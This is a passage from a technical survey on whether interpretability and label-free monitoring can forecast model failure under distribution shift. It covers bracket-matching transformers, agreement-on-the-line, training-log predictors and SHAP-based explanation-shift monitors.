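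The prompt-editing agent eases one of the main limits of behavioral probes, because a person no longer has to guess in advance which feature matters. A full investigation costs about one to two dollars. But the agent starts from responses that look odd. If Gemma had relied on the input names in a script where they happened to suggest the right range, its answer would have been correct, and the agent would have had no reason to investigate.

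## Forecasting failure before the data change

Forecasting a model's failure is a harder test than examining the model afterward, when an auditor knows what to look for. Researchers study the model on in-distribution data alone, predict how it will behave on a different kind of data, and only then run it on that data. If such forecasts were reliable, a developer could reject an unsound model before conditions changed. Lee and colleagues call detecting generalization failures a significant challenge for current interpretability methods.

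### Counting brackets or nesting them

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, made such forecasts for 270 small transformers that judge strings of brackets. The training data fit two rules. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j characters of a string of length n. The counting rule accepts the string if

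o(n) = c(n).

The nesting rule also requires that

o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n,

so that no bracket closes before its partner has opened. The string "())(()" separates the two rules:

| Position j | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| o(j) − c(j) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The string has three opening and three closing brackets, so the counting rule accepts it. At position 3, more brackets have closed than opened, so the nesting rule rejects it.

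Li and colleagues kept strings like this out of training. Half of their training strings satisfied both rules and half satisfied neither, so a model could classify them all correctly using either rule. They then tested the models on 1,000 new strings that satisfied only the counting rule. The correct answer was to reject every string, so a model that checks the nesting scores 100% and one that only counts scores 0%.

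The models had one, two or three layers and differed in number of attention heads, strength of weight decay, initial weights and order of training strings. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On the new strings, 66 models scored 0% and 28 scored at least 90%. Only three rejected every new string, so many of the others described as following the nesting rule follow it only approximately.

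### Attention heads as a forecast

A model gives its verdict at an end-of-string marker, and Li and colleagues recorded how much attention each head pays from that marker to each bracket. They call a position a violation if more brackets have closed than opened by that point, as at position 3 above. A head tracks violations in a string if it gives every violation more attention than any non-violation, or if it gives every violation less. A head is hierarchical if it does this in at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and non-violations. Familiar strings are enough to find such heads, because many strings that break both rules, such as "())", contain violations.

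Li and colleagues tested the forecast that a model with at least one hierarchical head will follow the nesting rule. They used the 180 models with two or three layers and counted a model as following the rule if it got more than half of the new strings right. Of the models with a hierarchical head, 96% followed the rule, but only 68% of all the models that followed the rule had such a head. Earlier theoretical work had shown that a transformer can check nesting with almost uniform attention, so some models may follow the rule without a visible hierarchical head.

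The researchers also compared different ways of ranking models they had held out. The scores are AUROCs, so 0.5 would be chance.

| Basis of the forecast | Random held-out models | Models with unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

A developer who has seen how models with the same settings behave can forecast better from the settings than from the internals. For a new combination of depth and weight decay, the settings are almost useless, but the internals still help. The first column probably overstates how well all three methods work, because a third of the models have one layer. Those models never learn nesting and never have hierarchical heads, so they are easy to classify. The second column excludes them because only settings that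 produce both outcomes can be scored.

The general attention statistics include the largest attention weight and how much attention falls on the end of the string. They don't measure nesting, yet they forecast slightly better than the hierarchical heads. The experiment shows that a model's internals contain information about its future behavior, but it is weaker evidence that researchers need to understand those internals to use that information.

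Li and colleagues repeated the test on 79 transformers that turn statements into questions, the task in which a model can move either the first auxiliary verb or the main one. The models had about 19 million parameters each and differed essentially only in their random seeds. The indicator was a head in the first three layers that put more than 20% of its attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. It predicted the correct rule with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85. These figures imply that about 45 of the 59 models with such a head (76%) followed the correct rule on new sentences, compared with about 8 of the 20 without one (40%). The indicator is therefore useful, but forecasting the correct rule for every model would have been right about two thirds of the time.

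### Heads that suppress the rule they predict

Nearly all the hierarchical heads in the bracket models belong to two types. A violation-detecting head always gives more attention to violations. A sign-matching head does so only if the last position in the string is a violation, and otherwise gives more attention to non-violating positions. Both types are consistent with the nesting rule, so one might assume that both help to apply it.

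To test whether these heads affect which rule a model follows, the researchers made every head in a model spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. In models with violation-detecting heads, accuracy on the new strings fell, which suggests that those heads support the rule. In models with sign-matching heads, accuracy rose, so the heads' attention had been making the models follow the nesting rule less, even though the presence of such heads predicted that a model would follow it. Changing one head at a time had weaker effects in the same directions. In the question models, evening out the indicator heads' attention changed accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point, so the presence of those heads predicts the rule, but they play no measurable part in applying it.

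However, Li and colleagues classified heads for this comparison by their behavior on the new strings. A quarter of the heads classified as sign-matching on familiar strings switch to favoring violations on new ones. When they instead classified heads by their behavior on familiar strings, as a forecaster would have to, flattening attention tended to lower accuracy on new strings for both types. A forecaster could not have known in advance which heads would suppress the rule.

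Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads might be a side effect of learning to nest, with no function of their own, or that they might work on familiar strings and malfunction on new ones. The heads are not simply left over from early training, because they appear more often in models trained with weight decay, which tends to remove unused parts.

### Leftover circuits

Some one-layer models did have what looks like a remnant. On the new strings, 18 of them ignored both rules and accepted exactly the strings that began with "(". About 55% of the new strings began with ")", so these models scored about 55%. They cannot have used this rule on familiar strings, where they scored at least 99%. The rule would have scored 75% there, because it accepts every properly nested string but also half of the bad ones.

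The researchers propose that a circuit for the first bracket forms early in training and that the model later learns to override it, but only on the kind of string it trains on. They did not locate this circuit, so its existence remains a hypothesis. All 18 models came from the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay. Every one-layer model with weight decay ended up counting. Many other one-layer models also had close to 55% accuracy on new strings at some stage of training. At the five saved checkpoints, models in that range almost always based their answers on the first bracket.

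If they are right, a model can carry a rule that has no detectable effect on its answers to in-distribution inputs. Checkpoint studies can show when a model changes its rule, but the old rule may remain afterward in a leftover circuit.

### Prediction and causal explanation

Many interpretability researchers accept an explanation only after an intervention has confirmed it. If an attention head is supposed to implement a rule, for example, disabling the head should make the model worse at following that rule. Li and colleagues argue that an interpretation should also be judged by whether it predicts behavior on unseen inputs. They compare this to genetics, where correlational studies have linked red hair to differences in how people respond to painkillers. Such a link can be useful to a doctor before anyone knows the mechanism.

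Their experiment also shows that a causal finding, like a correlation, can hold for some inputs and fail for others. Flattening attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so a researcher who intervened only on familiar data might have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered. The same intervention had large effects on the new strings, and across models its effects on the two kinds of string were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suspect that models have backup circuits that compensate on familiar data but become unreliable elsewhere.

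Causal analysis has produced successful forecasts too, and Li and colleagues cite two. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that internal features with a causal role predicted a language model's errors under simulated shifts better than features without one. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) inspected attention patterns and used them to construct a kind of visual illusion that made a model fail as predicted. These results count against giving up causal tests, but they don't support the stronger claim that we can learn about a behavior only from internal patterns that cause it.

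A reliable indicator is enough for deciding whether to release a model, but repairing the model requires knowing the causes of failure. For example, adding sign-matching heads to strengthen the nesting rule might have weakened it. An indicator also needs to be calibrated. Li and colleagues could do this by measuring how hundreds of similar models behaved on new strings, but the developer of a large language model may have only one model.

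To forecast failure, an interpretation has to remain valid when the inputs change. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) names this as a condition for its hope that interpretability could act as a "test set for safety". It reports an encouraging sign from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, where features that a sparse autoencoder had learned from text alone also responded to images of the same things. In the bracket models, hierarchical heads stayed hierarchical on new strings 77% of the time.

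*AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, by Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (July 2026), announces a competition to forecast failure in much larger models. Entrants receive an olympiad-level mathematics problem that a model has solved correctly, and must forecast, partly from the model's internals, whether it will also solve altered versions. The organizers tried two simple methods on a model with 8 billion parameters. A probe of its activations was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on its confidence signals 69%, where guessing would give 50%. Both figures are the best from several types of classifier, and they varied by 7.5 and 10 points respectively between rounds of testing, so the probe may be little better than guessing. The confidence classifier did better, but it relies on how sure the model is while it reasons, which may have little to do with the mechanism behind its answer.

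### Warnings from the training log

The forecasts above start from a finished model. In the October 2026 experiment mentioned earlier, Monin tried to predict degradation during training. His networks sorted handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9, and a colored pixel in the corner of every training image revealed the correct group. He defined degradation as a gap of more than 5 percentage points between accuracy with and without the pixel that lasted for most of the next 90 training steps.

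The predictor never sees an image without the pixel. It uses nine signals from the training run:

- the loss and accuracy on the current batch
- the size of the gradient and the size of the weights
- how far the weights have moved in the last step and since the start
- the network's confidence, its confidence when it is right, and the entropy (spread) of its predictions

For each signal, Monin computed the current value and the mean, standard deviation and slope over the last 100 steps. A logistic regression then predicted whether degradation would begin within the next 200 steps. He trained it on small convolutional networks and also applied it, without retraining, to a fully connected network. Half of the test cases were positive, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

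| Information used | Convolutional networks | Fully connected networks |
|---|---|---|
| All nine signals | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Confidence and entropy | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Weights and gradients | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Training step only | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The predictor was wrong in 26% of the cases from convolutional networks and in 28% to 29% of cases from two further sets of runs. In runs where no lasting gap appeared, the full predictor, which also used recent history, raised a false alarm in about 3% of windows, while a version that used only current values did so in 75% to 82%. This rate can't be calculated for the fully connected networks because all of their runs degraded.

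These scores also apply only to selected runs. Monin needed at least 500 steps before the gap opened, so he excluded runs that degraded too early, which he identified using the images without the pixel. A developer copying the method would need a collection of past runs known to have failed, and could not tell whether a new run was one the predictor can handle. The shortcut also predicted the label perfectly. Networks trained on images without any pixel would be a useful control for checking whether the alarm responds to an approaching failure or just to a phase of rapid learning.

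*Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets* (Jithendrakumar, 2026) tested a different training signal, the number of "phase transitions", which are sudden changes in how well a layer's activations separate the classes. Among image networks with 18, 50 and 101 layers fine-tuned on ordinary photographs, those with more transitions tended to have lower test accuracy on two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 (correlation −0.84) and CIFAR-100 (−0.87). The correlation was only −0.19 when networks trained on CIFAR-10 were tested on corrupted versions of its images.

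The depth of the networks explains much of why this signal seems to work until the data change. On CIFAR-10, the 18-layer network averaged 0.7 transitions and the 101-layer network 8.7, and depth alone predicted accuracy better than the transitions did (a correlation of −0.93). When Jithendrakumar compared only networks of the same architecture, the correlation between transitions and accuracy on CIFAR-10 disappeared (+0.04). On the corrupted images, the three architectures scored between 63% and 66%, so a signal that mostly reflects depth had little difference in accuracy to predict. With only 15 networks, the true correlation on corrupted images could be anywhere from −0.62 to +0.32. The study gives no reason to expect this signal to distinguish a sound network from an unsound one with the same design.

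### Agreement between models

An older approach compares the answers of many models without examining their internals. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) built on an earlier finding about image classifiers. If one plots many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data, the points often lie close to a straight line, at least after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. One can use this line to estimate a model's accuracy on the shifted data from its accuracy on the familiar data, but finding the line seems to require labels for the shifted data.

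Baek and colleagues found a way around this. They counted how often two models give the same answer, which requires no labels, and plotted agreement on familiar data against agreement on shifted data. For neural networks, whenever accuracy fell on a line, agreement fell on nearly the same one. A developer can therefore estimate the slope a and the intercept b from agreement and use them to forecast accuracy:

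Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + b,

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. For CIFAR-10 photographs with artificial snow, agreement gives a = 0.766 and b = −0.266. A model with 95% accuracy on the original photographs then has a forecast of 84.0% on the snowy ones. The line fitted to the true accuracies gives 83.3%.

This is a forecast in a weaker sense, since the developer must already have examples of the new data, though they need not be labeled. A refined version, which also uses each model's agreement with the others, had an average error of 0.4 to 3.9 points on new or corrupted versions of common image collections. The error was 5.5 points on tissue samples from new hospitals (Camelyon17) and 5.0 points on wildlife photographs from new cameras. The method also works with checkpoints from a single training run, with errors of 2.2 and 3.6 points on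 two datasets, so a developer does not need to train many models.

The method fails in the cases that matter most here, where models with equal accuracy on familiar data perform differently on shifted data. If all models lie on one line, those with equal accuracy on familiar data will also do about equally well on shifted data, so it hardly matters which one a developer picks. On Camelyon17, however, models with the same accuracy on familiar data differed widely at the new hospitals. Agreement between models did not follow a line there either, which a developer could have noticed without labels. The lack of a line is a sign that accuracy on familiar data is no longer a good guide, but the method's forecasts are also less accurate in that case.

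*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapted the method to foundation models. In a broader test, *ODP-Bench*, by Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), compared ten ways of forecasting performance without labels, using 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. The table shows the rank correlation between the agreement-based forecasts and the models' true accuracy.

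| Test data | What changed | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Newly collected photographs | 1.00 |
| Waterbirds | Water birds shown on land | 0.47 |
| CelebA | Blond men, rare in training | 0.16 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays of ill women | −0.53 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue from new hospitals | −0.64 |

On Waterbirds, CelebA and CheXpert, a shortcut that predicts the label in training fails in the test group. On each dataset, at most one of the ten methods had a rank correlation above 0.7. Yu and colleagues think overconfidence is the cause. A model that has learned to associate blond hair with women can predict with high confidence that a blond man is not blond. Agreement between models has a related weakness, because models that share a shortcut make the same mistakes. If every model in a collection relies on the second feature in the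 two-feature example, they all agree both before and after that feature becomes random, even though their accuracy falls from 90% to 50%.

All the images in each of these three test groups also have the same correct answer, which might itself have made the methods work poorly. Yu and colleagues checked this by testing five of the methods on another dataset, one category at a time and without a strong shortcut. Four of the five still worked well for most categories. The three groups are small, with 180 to 661 images and 30 models each, so the exact correlations are uncertain.

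### Monitoring a fixed model without labels

Once a model is in use, its developer may receive new inputs every day but learn the correct answers months later or never. If nobody updates the model, no reliance shift occurs, and monitoring can at most warn that the model's decision basis may be unsuitable for the data it now receives.

The usual monitors compare the distribution of a model's new inputs or outputs with that of the old ones. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) propose comparing explanations instead. They compute Shapley values for held-out familiar cases and for new cases, then train a simple classifier to tell the two sets of values apart. If the classifier's AUROC stays near 0.5, the features contribute to the outputs as before. If it is higher, the classifier's weights indicate which features' contributions have changed.

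In a small example, a model predicts x1 + x2. In the training data, x1 is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and x2 between 1 and 2. In the new data, the ranges are swapped. Each feature's Shapley value is its value minus its training average, so the two are x1 − 0.5 and x2 − 1.5. An old case with x1 = 0.4 and x2 = 1.6 gets a prediction of 2.0, with contributions of −0.1 and +0.1. A new case with x1 = 1.6 and x2 = 0.4 also gets 2.0, but with contributions of +1.1 and −1.1. The predictions have the same distribution as before, so a monitor that checks only outputs detects no change, although the new Shapley values no longer overlap with the old ones.

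Since Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, any change in the distribution of predictions must also change the explanations. As the example shows, the explanations can also change when the distribution of predictions does not. Monitoring the inputs would have caught this change too, but explanations have the advantage of ignoring features that the model ignores. When Mougan and colleagues shifted a feature unrelated to the label, an input test detected the shift but the explanations did not change. Explanations can also reveal a change in how features combine. When the correlation between two inputs rose from 0 to 0.2, tests on each input separately found nothing, while tests on the Shapley values were overwhelmingly positive. A monitor that examines inputs jointly can also detect such a change.

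None of this shows that the model has become less accurate. The table also includes model B from the two-feature example, which uses only the second feature.

| Change in the data | Each input alone | Predictions | Shapley values | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 and x2 exchange ranges | Change | Same | Change | Same, if the label is still x1 + x2 |
| An ignored feature shifts | Change | Same | Same | Same |
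| Model B's second feature becomes random | Same | Same | Same | Falls from 90% to 50% |

In the last row, the second feature is still "yes" half of the time, so B's answers and their explanations look the same as before. Only monitoring the inputs jointly would reveal a change, because the two features used to agree in 82% of cases and now agree in 50%. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a change in the relation between features and labels, and that it does not predict a loss of performance.

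Another test of the detector used US census data and a model trained on Californians in 2014 to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. Among the states and territories in 2018, the explanations for the model's predictions had shifted most for Puerto Rico, mainly because of citizenship status. An engineer could use this result to decide where to look, but not to determine whether the predictions for Puerto Rico were worse.

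### Stable explanations of a failing model

In *FMMO*, Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (September 2026) found explanations that hardly changed while performance dropped. They trained tree-based models, added noise to the test data and compared the most important features before and after, ranked by average SHAP values. They also fitted one decision tree to imitate each model's answers on the original data and another to imitate its answers on the noisy data, then compared the features the two trees used. The table gives some of the results for random forests. Overlap is the share of features in either top-five list that appear in both.

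| Data and type of noise | AUROC before | AUROC after | Overlap, SHAP | Overlap, imitating tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, Gaussian | 94.7 | 84.6 | 100% | 67% |
| Crime rates, uniform | 90.2 | 81.1 | 56% | 11% |
| Household spending, Gaussian | 87.0 | 87.0 | 100% | 25% |
| German credit, Gaussian | 75.7 | 75.7 | 100% | 100% |

The synthetic data give the clearest example, with AUROC falling by ten points while the top five SHAP features stayed in the same order. In the crime data, however, the SHAP rankings did change when performance dropped. Performance did not change for household spending or German credit, so stable explanations were appropriate there.

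The imitating tree is more sensitive, and Zafar and colleagues recommend using it together with SHAP and other monitors. However, it changed drastically on household spending, where performance did not drop. Fitting a new tree to noisy data may be enough to change its features. The combined system raised an alert in all 22 listed tests, including those with no drop in AUROC, so an alert did not show whether performance had dropped. The researchers acknowledge that they focused on catching real problems and did not test how often the system raises false alarms.

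These results don't contradict Mougan and colleagues, who compare distributions of Shapley values rather than rankings of average importance. A ranking discards most of the information in those values. In the x1 + x2 example, the average size of each feature's contribution rises from 0.25 to 1, but the two features are tied before and after the exchange, so a ranking would show no change even though the distributions no longer overlap. A detector that used all the SHAP values might have detected the noise in the synthetic data, but it could not have measured the damage. The researchers changed the inputs and kept the labels, which weakens the relation between the recorded features and the correct answers, and SHAP values don't depend on the correct answers.

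Zafar and colleagues also compared errors between groups after adding strong noise to age and race in the COMPAS data on reoffending. The false positive rate, which is the share of actual negatives that a model wrongly flags, rose from 37.8% to 70.4% for the protected group and from 10.2% to 36.2% for the privileged group. Accuracy fell by only about four points in each group. Age was not among the top five SHAP features before or after the noise was added, so the researchers warn that an auditor who relied on stable explanations would have approved the model.

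A much simpler monitor, a count of the people the model flags, would probably have caught this failure. If false positives rise that sharply while accuracy barely moves, the model must be flagging far more people, and counting them requires neither labels nor explanations. Scores that don't depend on a decision threshold, such as AUROC, can hide such changes. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) describes a fake-news detector with an AUROC of 0.987 on topics absent from its training data. At the threshold in use, about 30% of the articles it flagged were genuine.
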